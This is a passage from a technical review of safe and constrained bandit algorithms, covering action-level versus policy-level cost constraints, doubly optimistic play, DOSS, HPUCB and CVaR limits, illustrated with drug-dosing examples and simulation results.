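Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL with a generic algorithm that, like LC-LUCB, multiplies the reward width by a fixed factor. They ran 30 trials with 10 random directions. ROFUL had lower average regret when they drew the limit between 0.25 and 1. When they drew it between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar and ROFUL's results varied more. In a separate test with 10 segments, ROFUL clearly outperformed Safe-PE, although Safe-PE's regret bound grows more slowly with d.

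### Safe actions that the learner can never reach

When costs are not linear, a learner may learn little about a large step from a small one. Food, for example, keeps safely in a refrigerator or at high heat, but bacteria multiply at temperatures in between. Let x = 0 be the cold end and x = 1 the hot end, and let the mean cost be 1.6·x(1 − x). With τ = 0.2, temperatures are safe up to 0.146 and from 0.854 upwards.

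Suppose the learner starts at the cold end and knows only that the cost never changes faster than 1.6 per unit of x. It can move gradually up towards 0.146, but it cannot cross the unsafe range. If the hot end offers more reward, the learner loses the difference in every round. Pacchiano and colleagues conclude that they cannot extend their results for nonlinear costs to the action-level constraint, because some safe actions may be impossible to explore safely. OPNLB avoids the problem by mixing policies, which here would mean sometimes trying temperatures that may be unsafe.

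Sridharan and Yoo give a more precise account of when safe learning is possible. Their learner starts with a class of candidate cost functions and discards those that do not fit the data. An action belongs to the optimistic set if it is safe under at least one remaining candidate, and to the pessimistic set if it is safe under all of them. A standard learning method first produces a distribution over the optimistic set. The learner then converts it into a distribution over the pessimistic set, so every action it might draw is safe.

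The conversion usually loses some reward. This is acceptable if the substitute actions also provide information, which Sridharan and Yoo measure by how much the remaining candidates disagree about those actions' costs. Their regret bound is small when some conversion keeps the lost reward in proportion to the information gained. For linear costs, shortening the step, as ROFUL does, is enough, and the regret is of order (d/τ)·√T, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even when an adversary chooses the losses, as long as the learner sees the whole loss function after each round. The best earlier bound for that problem was of order T^(2/3).

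If no conversion works, the learner can get stuck. Sridharan and Yoo prove that, in the long run, there is then a set of safe actions such that even if the learner knows all their costs exactly, it can't show that any other action is safe. If the best action in this set earns c* less than the best safe action overall, the regret is at least c*·T. In the food example, the temperatures up to 0.146 form such a set.

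Nonlinearity alone does not cause this. If the learner knew that the cost had the form k·x(1 − x), it could work out k from measurements at low temperatures and infer that the hot end is safe. Shortening the step also works when the cost is a known, strictly increasing function of a linear score. In both cases, the costs of nearby actions determine the costs of distant ones.

### Why do LC-LUCB and OPLB have regret of the same order?

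Both regret bounds are of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T, although LC-LUCB must choose a safe action in every round and OPLB only needs a policy whose expected cost is safe. The proofs are nearly identical. OPLB treats a policy's average action as LC-LUCB treats a single action, and it moves towards the safe action by changing probabilities, whereas LC-LUCB shortens the step. OPLB's bound has an extra term for the random draw of actions, which grows only as √(dT).

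The benchmarks can differ, since the best mixed policy may earn more than the best safe action. The stricter constraint lowers LC-LUCB's benchmark but also restricts the learner, so the lower benchmark does not make its task easier. Both algorithms must learn the same unknown vectors and stay closer to the safe action while they are uncertain. Regret measures the reward lost in this process and excludes the reward that the stricter constraint rules out even when the learner knows all the means.

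A constraint on every action also requires more structure in the action set than a constraint on expected cost. LC-LUCB's regret bound requires a star-convex set, while OPLB's holds for any set of actions, including unrelated arms. With unrelated arms, any algorithm that must keep every action safe can have regret proportional to T.

Suppose τ = 0.2 and a doctor can give drug A or drug B at any dose but cannot combine them. A full dose of A has reward 0.4 and cost 0.1, and a full dose of B has reward 1 and cost 0.6. The best safe action is a full dose of A, since the largest safe dose of B has a reward of only 0.33. The best mixed policy gives a full dose of B one time in five and a full dose of A otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.52, but each full dose of B has a mean cost of three times the limit.

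Over 10,000 rounds, the benchmarks are 4,000 for LC-LUCB and 5,200 for OPLB. If both algorithms had a regret of 500, LC-LUCB would earn 3,500 and OPLB 4,700. If the doctor could combine the drugs and their effects added up, 0.8 of a dose of A with 0.2 of a dose of B would be a single safe action that earns 0.52 per round, and the two benchmarks would be equal.

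## Do unsafe actions stop once the costs are known?

They do not stop under the policy-level constraint if the best mixed policy itself uses an unsafe arm. In the running example, a policy that plays arm 2 with probability pₜ earns 0.5 + 0.5pₜ, which is 0.5·(0.1 − pₜ) less than the benchmark. Adding this up over 10,000 rounds gives

total regret = 500 − 0.5·Σₜ pₜ,

and hence

expected plays of arm 2 = Σₜ pₜ = 1,000 − 2·(total regret).

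A learner with no regret plays arm 2 about 1,000 times, and one with a regret of 50 plays it about 900 times. A learner that never played arm 2 would have a regret of 500.

Chen and colleagues base their objection to the policy-level constraint on this result. In an ordinary bandit, the learner plays a bad arm temporarily, to find out that it is bad. Under the policy-level constraint, the learner keeps playing bad arms at the same rate after it has learned every mean, and a better learner plays them more often.

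The same holds whenever randomizing raises the benchmark. As shown earlier, a policy that draws an unsafe action with probability p earns at most S(τ) + p·(r_max − S(τ)). If regret grows more slowly than T, the long-run share of unsafe draws must therefore be at least

(M(τ) − S(τ)) / (r_max − S(τ)).

This is 10 percent in the running example. In the four-arm problem of Pacchiano and colleagues, it is 50 percent at τ = 0.1.

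### A regret that gives no credit for unsafe reward

Chen and colleagues keep the best safe action a* as the benchmark and define regret as

Σₜ max{ r(a*) − r(Aₜ), c(Aₜ) − τ }.

The charge for each play is the larger of its reward shortfall and its excess cost. The table shows these charges for τ = 0.1 when arm 1 is the best safe action.

| Arm | Mean reward | Mean cost | Reward shortfall | Excess cost | Charge per play |
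|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effective, slightly unsafe | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Safe, less effective | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Less effective and unsafe | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each play of arm 2 subtracts 0.5 from ordinary regret against a*, so 1,000 plays would give a regret of −500. The new definition gives 900 for the same plays. No play adds a negative amount under this definition, so neither a high reward nor a later safe round can offset an unsafe one.

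The penalty for choosing a slightly unsafe arm is small by design. Chen and colleagues consider slightly more nausea in a few patients acceptable if it helps to find an effective drug. The definition also gives equal weight to a unit of lost reward and a unit of excess cost, so their relative importance depends on how the designer scales them.

### How the learner drops an unsafe arm

OPB uses high estimates of both reward and cost. Chen and colleagues call their algorithm doubly optimistic because it uses high estimates of reward but low estimates of cost. Their algorithm has no mixed policy.

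1. The learner plays every arm once.
2. In each later round, it computes a lower confidence bound on each arm's mean cost and keeps the arms whose bound is at most τ. These are the arms that could still be safe, given the data.
3. Among them, it plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on mean reward, then observes a reward and a cost.

The optimistic test admits every arm that might be safe, and each play of an unsafe arm provides evidence that the arm is unsafe. Without a known safe arm, a pessimistic test would be useless at the start because no arm would pass it.

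The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler divergence

d(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which measures how quickly data with mean p rule out a mean of q. After n plays with average cost ĉ, the lower bound is the smallest q below ĉ for which n·d(ĉ‖q) ≤ γₜ. The theory uses γₜ = ln t + 3 ln ln t, and the simulations use only ln t.

In the running example, arm 2 always costs 1, and d(1‖q) = ln(1/q). With the simpler γₜ, the lower bound after n plays is therefore t^(−1/n), which is at most 0.1 when t ≥ 10ⁿ. Arm 2 also has the highest possible reward bound, so the learner plays it whenever it passes the test, which happens in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. With the compulsory play in round 2, the learner plays arm 2 five times.

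An eliminated arm can therefore return. The test becomes more lenient as t grows, so the learner occasionally tries an arm again in case its early data were misleading. The leniency also protects the best safe arm. The proof bounds the expected number of rounds in which the learner wrongly excludes that arm at about 17 from round 3 to round 10,000.

### How many unsafe plays does the theory allow?

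For large T, the expected number of plays of an unsafe arm a is at most about

ln T / max{ d(c(a)‖τ), d(r(a)‖r(a*)) },

where the second divergence counts only if the arm earns less than a*. Regret adds up the plays of all arms, each multiplied by its charge, so both regret and the number of unsafe plays grow only with the logarithm of T. An arm that is both unsafe and less effective can fail on either ground, and the faster of the two determines its bound.

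For arm 2, the leading term after 10,000 rounds is ln(10,000)/ln(10) = 4 plays. That figure leaves out lower-order terms, which can be larger than the leading one. Chen and colleagues' finite-time bound on the expected number of plays is

(ln T + 3 ln ln T)/d(y‖τ) + 2/min{1, d(y‖c(a))}

for any y between τ and c(a). It comes to about 8.9 for arm 2, whose costs have no noise. If each cost is either 0 or 1 and the mean is 0.3, the leading term is 60 plays, but the best choice of y gives a bound of about 380. The best mixed policy would play such an arm in 3,333 of the 10,000 rounds when its reward is 1 and arm 1 is the alternative.

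The number of unsafe plays can be large if an arm's mean cost is barely above the limit. For a mean cost of 0.101, the leading term of the bound is about 1.7 million plays, so the bound doesn't restrict unsafe plays in a run of 10,000 rounds. The learner might play the arm in every round, but its excess cost would add only 10 to the regret. A separate regret bound of √(28KT ln T) + 6K ln ln T + 32 holds however small the differences between arms are, but no comparable bound exists for the number of unsafe plays.

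Chen and colleagues prove that any algorithm that rarely plays the wrong arms on every problem must still play each of them at least a logarithmic number of times. Their proof changes one arm's means so that it becomes the best safe arm, a change that an algorithm would miss if it had stopped playing that arm. For an unsafe arm whose mean reward is at least that of a*, the lower bound matches the leading term above. For an unsafe arm with a lower mean reward, the two can differ by a factor of up to two.

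### Random sampling instead of confidence bounds

Chen and colleagues also adapt Thompson sampling. One version keeps the cost test but replaces each reward bound with a random draw from the learner's posterior distribution, its updated belief about the arm's mean reward. The second version also replaces the cost bound with a low quantile of the posterior for cost. Both have logarithmic regret bounds, although the second has a somewhat larger constant.

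A single random draw of an arm's cost does not work as a safety test. If the best safe arm's mean cost equals the limit τ, the draw exceeds τ about half the time, even when the estimate is accurate. The learner therefore keeps excluding that arm, and regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Simulations with three arms and a limit equal to the middle arm's cost confirmed this.

### What did the simulations find?

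Chen and colleagues compared their confidence-bound algorithm with two policy-based ones over 100 trials of 50,000 rounds each. One was the optimistic-pessimistic method of Pacchiano and colleagues. The other, by Agrawal and Devanur, also chooses mixed policies but uses optimistic cost estimates. All three used the same type of confidence bound, and every reward and cost was 0 or 1.

The first problem had four arms with mean rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Each arm's mean cost equaled its mean reward, and the cost limit was 0.5, so only arm 4 was unsafe. Both policy-based methods kept playing it, and their unsafe plays grew linearly with the number of rounds.

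Chen and colleagues attribute this to two equally good policies: always playing arm 3, or playing arms 2 and 4 half the time each. Many other policies are equally good, because every policy with an expected cost of 0.5 also earns 0.5. For example, one plays arm 4 five times in six and arm 1 otherwise. These policies all have the same regret against the policy-level benchmark, so minimizing that regret does not favor arm 3.

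The second problem raised arm 3's reward to 0.6, so the only optimal policy was to always play it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm played the unsafe arm about 550 times, close to the leading term, ln(50,000)/d(0.6‖0.5) = 537. The policy-based methods played it at least 8,000 times, or 16 percent of rounds. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to these methods searching over all mixed policies, which gives them more choices to explore.

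Unsafe plays need not continue indefinitely in this second problem. When cost is weighted by λ = 1.2, a permissible policy loses at least 0.12 times the probability it gives to arm 4. A learner that meets the policy-level constraint with regret of order √T therefore makes at most order √T unsafe plays. The 8,000 plays reflect a slow start. In the running example, by contrast, the number of unsafe plays keeps growing linearly.

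Agrawal and Devanur's method made more unsafe plays than Pacchiano and colleagues' method but had lower regret under the new definition. In the second problem, each unsafe play adds 0.1 to the regret, while a play of the safe arm 2 adds 0.2, so a method can make more unsafe plays and still have lower regret. The comparison also counts something that neither policy-based method was designed to minimize.

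A more realistic test used results from a phase 2 trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. The reward was the response rate and the cost was the infection rate.

| Dose | Response rate | Infection rate | Status at τ = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 0.360 | 0.160 | Safe |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.259 | Unsafe |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.184 | Best safe dose |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.209 | Safe |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.293 | Unsafe |

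For 50,000 rounds, the leading terms are about 570 plays of the 300 mg dose and 320 of the 25 mg dose. The 25 mg figure would be about 1,580 if the learner could reject that dose only for its infection rate, but the dose's low response rate lets the learner reject it sooner. Over 500 trials, both regret and unsafe plays stayed within the theoretical bounds. The version that uses posteriors for both reward and cost did best, though the simulated data suited its assumptions.

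A small change in the limit would make a large difference. At τ = 0.19, the 150 mg dose is unsafe by 0.019, and the leading term for that dose alone is about 9,500 plays, though the corresponding regret is only about 180.

### Two records compared

The table shows the expected plays of arm 2 in the running example. The doubly optimistic learner uses γₜ = ln t.

| Rounds | Best mixed policy | Doubly optimistic learner |
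|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 7 |

The best mixed policy never violates the policy-level constraint. The doubly optimistic learner violates it in each of its few unsafe rounds, because it then plays arm 2 with certainty and its expected cost is 1 instead of 0.1. A designer who needs every round's expected cost to stay below the limit cannot use this learner, even though it makes far fewer unsafe plays.

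Over 10,000 rounds, the mixed policy earns a reward of 5,500 and the doubly optimistic learner earns 5,002.5. The difference of 497.5 comes from the mixed policy's 995 additional unsafe plays, each of which adds 0.5. Pacchiano and colleagues accept this trade-off between reward and safety for many applications, but Chen and colleagues reject it for clinical trials.

Their own algorithm does not guarantee a safe action in any particular round either. With 20 drugs of which 15 are unsafe, at least 15 of the first 20 patients receive an unsafe drug. This is a consequence of doing without a known safe arm, since a learner that must keep every action safe cannot explore unrelated arms at all.

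The bounds also limit the average number of unsafe plays across runs, but a single run can be much worse. Chen and colleagues ran one simulation 500 times, for 50,000 rounds each, using a less cautious cost quantile for which they had no proven bound. One run had a regret of about 2,100. Each wrong play added 0.1 to the regret, so the learner chose a wrong arm about 21,000 times in that run.

### When every dose is a little too high

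With separate arms, each unsafe arm exceeds the limit by a fixed amount, so enough data will show that it is unsafe, but a dose can exceed the limit by any amount, however small. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) extends doubly optimistic play to this case. Its algorithm, DOSS, plays the action with the highest optimistic reward among those that would be safe under at least one plausible set of cost coefficients.

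They measure the total reward shortfall and excess cost separately, counting only the positive part of each round's value. Both totals grow no faster than d√T, up to logarithmic factors. If linear inequalities define the safe actions, the reward shortfall grows only like log²T, but the excess cost can still grow like √T.

An example from the paper shows why no algorithm can make both totals logarithmic. A dose x between 0 and 1 has reward x and cost ax, the cost limit is 1/4, and a is either 0.495 or 0.505. The largest safe dose is about 0.505 if a is 0.495, and about 0.495 if a is 0.505. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the learner needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to tell the two cases apart.

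Suppose it gives a dose of 0.5 in the meantime. If a = 0.495, it loses about 0.005 in reward per round, or 50 in total. If a = 0.505, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.0025 per round, or 25 in total. A smaller dose would increase the lost reward in the first case, and a larger dose would increase the excess cost in the second. Over T rounds, if the two values of a differ by an amount of order 1/√T, at least one of these totals grows like √T.

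DOSS resolves this uncertainty in favour of reward. In the example, it uses a lower bound on a, so in every round in which the bound holds, it gives at least the largest safe dose, and slightly more unless the bound is exact. This excess shrinks towards zero, but unsafe actions may never stop. LC-LUCB, the pessimistic algorithm for the action-level constraint, uses an upper bound on a and approaches the largest safe dose from below.

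Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) defend small violations on practical grounds in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, an earlier version of the same work. They argue that a slightly larger fall in a liver-function score has almost the same effect on a patient, that engineers often build in wide safety margins, and that even a safe action will harm some patients because the limit applies only to a mean. If a designer ignores violations smaller than some fixed ε > 0, both totals grow only like log²T.

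A known safe action may also be harder to find than it seems. Gangrade and colleagues describe a treatment in which each dose of one compound requires a proportional dose of another to control its side effects. The constraint is a₁x₁ − a₂x₂ ≤ 0. Giving no treatment satisfies it with a safety gap of zero, so pessimistic methods cannot start from there. DOSS requires only that some safe action exists.

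The main drawback of DOSS is computation. Choosing the action is NP-hard, and a standard relaxation solves (2d)^(m+1) optimization problems per round for m constraints. With nine features and nine constraints, that is more than three trillion problems. R-COLTS, introduced by Gangrade and Saligrama alongside S-COLTS, instead draws several noisy versions of the reward and cost estimates. It solves a problem with linear constraints for each version and plays the solution with the highest estimated reward. The number of versions grows only with log t. The bounds on reward shortfall and excess cost are both of order d^(3/2)·√T, a factor of √d larger than those of DOSS.

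The method was run 100 times, for 50,000 rounds each, on a problem with nine features and nine constraints. With one noisy version per round, the median reward shortfall was about 600 and the total excess cost was roughly 3,300, an average of 0.066 per round, or about a quarter of the limit of 0.27. Drawing a second version each round reduced the shortfall substantially and raised the excess cost slightly. S-COLTS, which starts from a known safe action, had no violations in any run on the same problem.

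### When each case is different

R-COLTS also works when the learner sees information about each patient before choosing, provided that reward and cost are linear in known features of the patient and the action. Its guarantees hold for any sequence of patients. S-COLTS extends easily to this setting only if one action is safe for every patient by a known margin, which Gangrade and Saligrama consider unrealistic. It would be more natural to assume that each type of patient has a safe action, but the margin would then vary between patients, and the learner might not know it for a new patient. Gangrade and Saligrama leave this problem open.

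Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, study a different contextual limit. In their example, a platform recommends films from several providers and must give each a minimum average revenue across all types of user. Their optimistic algorithm, OLP, has expected regret of order log²T and expected total violation of order √T. A second algorithm, OPLP, is pessimistic about the constraints and swaps the two rates if some policy exceeds every minimum. They prove that, for a particular set of problems with three arms and three types of user, regret and violation together must grow at least as fast as √T.

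They present the work of Chen and colleagues as making the same trade-off, but those algorithms keep both regret and unsafe plays logarithmic. This is possible because their benchmark is a single arm from a finite list, which the learner can identify. OLP's benchmark is a set of probabilities, which it can only approximate, like the dose in the previous example.

OLP and OPLP also measure violations on the mixed policy, averaged over user types, not on the arm drawn. A small total violation therefore means the policies were near or within the limit, but does not bound how often the learner drew any particular arm.

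## Does a safe mean cost make the outcome safe?

LC-LUCB and DOSS both converge on the largest dose whose mean cost is within the limit τ. When a full dose would be unsafe, this largest allowed dose has a mean cost of exactly τ. If the noise is symmetric around zero, about half the patients who receive it have a cost above τ. More data does not reduce that share, because a pessimistic learner raises its doses towards the largest allowed dose as its estimates improve.

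The action-level constraint also doesn't account for how widely costs vary around the mean. Suppose τ = 0.4 and two treatments both have a mean cost of 0.35. Their costs are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for the first treatment and 0.2 for the second. Both count as safe actions, but the cost exceeds τ in 0.6 percent of patients given the first treatment and 40 percent of those given the second.

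If the noise were the same for every action, a designer could lower the threshold by a fixed margin and run LC-LUCB unchanged, provided the known safe action met the lower threshold. Pacchiano and colleagues assume one noise bound for all actions, but their algorithm uses it only to set the size of the confidence sets. No single lower threshold suits the two treatments above, because keeping the second treatment's violations to 1 percent would require a threshold of about −0.07, which would also exclude the first treatment.

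### A margin that grows with the dose

Dragazis and Pacchiano study a model in which the dose changes both the mean and the spread. A patient who receives dose x has cost

C = g(x)·(c + ξ),

where c is the mean cost of a full dose for that patient and ξ is noise with mean zero. The function g describes how strongly each dose acts. It rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1, and the learner knows it, for example from earlier studies. The reward has the same form with its own mean and noise. Both means depend on the patient's features, so a patient with impaired kidneys may have a high c and need a lower dose.

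The learner must choose a dose for which P(C ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. It does not know the distribution of ξ, but it knows a number κ for which the noise is sub-Gaussian. This means that large values are about as rare as they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation κ, or rarer. For any positive dose with mean cost at most τ, it follows that

P(C ≥ τ) = P(ξ ≥ τ/g(x) − c) ≤ exp(−(τ/g(x) − c)²/(2κ²)).

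The right-hand side is at most δ if

g(x)·(c + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The dose multiplies the margin for noise as well as the mean, so the margin is small for small doses.

When g(x) = x, c = 0.5, κ = 0.1 and τ = 0.4, a limit on the mean cost allows a dose of up to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For δ = 0.01, the margin at full dose is 0.1·√(2 ln 100) = 0.303, so the outcome limit allows a dose of up to 0.4/(0.5 + 0.303), or about 0.5. The last column of the table assumes normal noise with standard deviation 0.1.

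| Limit | Largest dose | Mean cost | Chance that the cost exceeds τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost only | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Outcome, δ = 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.6% |
| Outcome, δ = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12% |
| Outcome, δ = 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.01% |

Most of the reduction in dose comes from replacing the limit on the mean with an outcome limit at δ = 0.1. Making violations much rarer after that lowers the dose only a little further, because the margin grows only with √(ln(1/δ)). Even a joint guarantee for 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.01 divided equally among them, allows a dose of 0.39.

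The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is stricter than needed for normal noise. At δ = 0.01, the actual violation rate is about an eighth of the permitted rate. A learner that knew the noise was normal could use the noise's exact 99th percentile and give a dose of 0.546.

### How the learner chooses a dose

The algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB (HPUCB), uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. In the linear version, each patient's full-dose mean reward and mean cost are linear functions of the patient's features, with unknown coefficients. Each round has four steps.

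1. The learner divides each past reward and cost by g(x) for the dose it gave, then estimates the coefficients by regularized least squares.
2. For the new patient, it computes an upper confidence bound U on the full-dose mean cost c.
3. It permits every dose for which g(x)·(U + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ. These doses form an interval that starts at zero.
4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the full-dose mean reward. If this is positive, the learner gives the largest permitted dose. If it is negative, the learner gives no dose.

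Suppose the learner in the example initially knows only that c is at most 1. Its first dose is then 0.4/1.303, or 0.31. The dose rises to 0.40 when U falls to 0.7 and to 0.44 when U reaches 0.6. As U approaches 0.5, the dose approaches 0.50 rather than 0.8, because the noise margin does not shrink.

The division in step 1 gives C/g(x) = c + ξ, so a tiny positive dose provides as much information about c as a full one. HPUCB therefore doesn't need inflated reward bounds to make it explore. LC-LUCB's noise is constant, so a fifth of a step adds only one twenty-fifth as much precision as a full step. HPUCB's advantage depends on all the noise shrinking with the dose. If a blood test had its own error with standard deviation 0.1, dividing the result by a dose of 0.01 would raise that standard deviation to 10.

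The model assumes that its safe starting action, a dose of zero, has no cost and no noise. This assumption suits harms caused only by the drug. In the arthritis trial described in the previous section, 16 percent of patients on a zero dose had infections, and the model has no term for this background risk.

### What the regret bound leaves out

The learner loses reward if it misjudges the benefit of treatment or withholds part of a dose because U is above c. Let m = κ√(2 ln(1/δ)). When the limit restricts both the best dose and the learner's dose, the difference in their strength g(x) is

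τ/(c + m) − τ/(U + m) = τ(U − c)/((c + m)(U + m)) ≤ (U − c)/τ.

The last step holds because both c + m and U + m are at least τ in this case. The regret from withheld doses is therefore at most a constant times the sum of the errors in U, divided by τ. With d features, Dragazis and Pacchiano obtain total regret of order

(1 + M/τ)·d√T,

up to logarithmic factors, where M is a known bound on the size of the full-dose means. For M = 1, this is the same order as LC-LUCB's bound when the safe action has zero reward and zero cost. They also prove a nonlinear version, which replaces the number of features with eluder dimensions. Only the cost part of that bound is divided by τ.

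The bound does not contain δ because the benchmark must leave the same margin for noise as the learner. If the reward is proportional to the dose, lowering the dose from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the reward by 38 percent in every round, and none of this loss counts as regret. Regret also excludes the loss from using a sufficient condition instead of the exact constraint. If the noise is normal and a full dose has mean reward 1, a learner with zero regret still earns about 480 less over 10,000 rounds than one that gives the exact permitted dose of 0.546.

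### Noise in the outcome and error in the estimate

The tolerance δ applies to noise in each patient's cost, and δ′ to errors in the confidence bounds. If the bounds hold and δ = 0.01, the expected number of violations among 10,000 patients is at most 100. With the normal noise in the example, the expected number is about 12 once the learner knows c.

A failed confidence bound affects many similar patients in the same way. Suppose the learner's upper bound on c is 0.3, but the true value is 0.5. The learner then gives a dose of 0.66, and 15 percent of such patients exceed the limit until the learner corrects the bound with new data.

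Reducing δ′ widens the confidence bounds only slightly, because they depend on it through a logarithm, and the extra width shrinks as data accumulate. Reducing δ, however, lowers the dose permanently.

### The measured violation rates

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared HPUCB with a baseline that limits only the expected cost. They ran simulations of 10,000 rounds with five random seeds, using randomly drawn coefficients and contexts. The table gives the share of rounds in which the cost exceeded τ.

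| τ | HPUCB | Expected-cost baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 23.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 20.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 13.2% |

At τ = 0.1 this is about 2 violations per run for HPUCB and 2,390 for the baseline. HPUCB's rate is the same at all ten thresholds tested, as expected under the model when the limit restricts the dose. A learner that knows c then exceeds the limit only when ξ > κ√(2 ln(1/δ)), a condition that does not involve τ. The paper gives neither δ nor the noise level for these runs, so the 0.02 percent cannot be compared with the rate the constraint allowed.

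At τ = 1, the baseline's violation rate of 13.2 percent is roughly that of a learner with no cost limit. The coefficient vectors and contexts all had length 1, so no dose could have a mean cost above 1, and a limit of 1 on the mean excluded nothing. This rate also implies that the noise was large compared with the mean costs.

It is unclear whether the baseline randomized. Dragazis and Pacchiano say only that it enforces the cost constraint in expectation, as in the work of Pacchiano and colleagues, which contains both LC-LUCB and the randomizing OPLB. Their abstract describes the usual constraint as a limit on the expected cost "of each action", which suggests that the baseline chose one dose per round without randomizing. If so, all its violations came from noise in the cost or errors in the estimates, and the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of random draws.

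A randomizing baseline could have exceeded the limit more often at the same expected cost. In the worked example, a policy that gives a full dose with probability 0.8 and no dose otherwise has the same expected cost as a constant dose of 0.8. With normal noise, a full dose exceeds the limit 84 percent of the time, so the randomized policy exceeds it 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the constant dose.

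The comparison covers violations but not reward, so it does not show how much reward was lost in exchange for the extra safety. The regret plots instead compare HPUCB with a variant that gives the cautious first-round dose half the time. Dragazis and Pacchiano report that the variant has similar regret and needs less computation. But over long runs, the variant's regret must grow in proportion to T if the first-round dose stays below the best permitted one.

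### The battery experiment

Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested HPUCB on NASA data from ageing lithium-ion batteries. The electric current was the dose, the change in voltage was the reward and the temperature was the cost. The context was a list of 2,048 numbers that the language model Gemma produced from the previous five time steps.

They fitted linear reward and cost models to about half the data, some 100,000 samples, and treated the fitted coefficients as the true ones when testing on the rest, which guaranteed the linearity that the theory requires. They report regret for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, but no violation rates. The experiment shows that the method can run with thousands of features, but not that it keeps real batteries below a temperature limit. They leave tests on clinical data to future work.

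### Is the noise in the harm or in the measurement?

Dragazis and Pacchiano attribute the noise to factors such as unobserved physiology or measurement error, but these two sources call for different limits. If patients differ physiologically, some suffer more toxicity than average, and the outcome margin protects them. If the noise is only measurement error, every patient in the example who receives a dose of 0.8 has a true toxicity of 0.4, and the margin reduces the dose for no benefit.

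Work on safe Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model to search for the best setting of an expensive experiment, often treats noise as measurement error. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) counts a violation when the true value of the constraint function is on the wrong side of the limit. With exact measurements, the optimizer can count its violations and keep their share below a chosen target. With noisy measurements, it can guarantee the target only with a certain probability. That probability reflects the optimizer's limited information about the true values, so it is closer to δ′ than to δ.

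### When the noise bound is wrong

HPUCB depends on κ for both its outcome margin and its confidence bounds. Suppose the learner in the example uses κ = 0.1, but the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2. Even if the learner knows c exactly, 6.5 percent of patients exceed the limit instead of the permitted 1 percent.

A designer who doesn't know κ can use an upper bound on it. Dragazis and Pacchiano note that one always exists when costs are bounded, but it can be very loose. If a full dose always costs between 0 and 1, the standard bound on κ is 0.5, and the condition then allows a dose of only 0.2. Yet a dose of 0.4 can never cost more than 0.4 in this model, so it is certain to be safe. A designer should use the limit based on the maximum cost whenever it allows a higher dose.

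Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, may have no finite κ. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) found in simulations that when noise is heavy-tailed and its spread varies, algorithms using standard confidence bounds explore too optimistically, which can lead to safety violations. The paper instead derives bounds from sampled noise scenarios, and this method kept a robot arm within its safety limit in a separate test.

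The noise assumption also makes large violations very unlikely, which the outcome constraint alone does not do. In the example, at the dose allowed for δ = 0.01, the probability of a cost of 0.5 or more is at most about three in a million.

### Limits on quantiles and tail averages

In finance, the (1 − δ)-quantile of a loss is called its value at risk (VaR):

v = the smallest number for which P(C ≤ v) ≥ 1 − δ.

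The probabilistic outcome constraint is the same as the requirement v ≤ τ. A stricter measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), also takes account of the size of the losses above v:

CVaR = v + E[max(C − v, 0)]/δ.

For continuous costs, CVaR is the average cost in the worst δ share of cases. It is never below VaR or the mean, so an action with CVaR at most τ satisfies both the outcome-level and action-level constraints. The earlier action that costs 100 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise has a VaR of 0 at δ = 0.05, but a CVaR of 100.

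The VaR and CVaR limits are close for well-behaved noise. In the dosing example with normal noise and δ = 0.01, the VaR limit allows a dose of 0.546 and the CVaR limit allows 0.522.

The VaR and CVaR limits differ much more for a mixed policy. In the running example with arms 1 and 2, let τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, and apply each limit to the policy's whole cost distribution. The VaR limit lets the policy play arm 2 in up to 10 percent of rounds. If the policy plays arm 2 with probability p ≤ 0.1, its CVaR is p/0.1, so the CVaR limit allows arm 2 in at most 1 percent of rounds. Neither limit bans the unsafe arm. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (2025) shows that a mixture of arms, rather than a single arm, optimizes many measures of variability, so replacing the mean with another risk measure does not necessarily remove the reason to randomize.

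Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, apply a CVaR limit, τ, to each arm. The goal is to find the arm with the lowest mean loss among those within the limit. Their algorithm, RC-LCB, resembles the doubly optimistic method of Chen and colleagues. RC-LCB keeps every arm whose CVaR could plausibly be within τ, then plays the one with the lowest plausible mean loss. If no arm passes, it plays the one with the lowest plausible CVaR.

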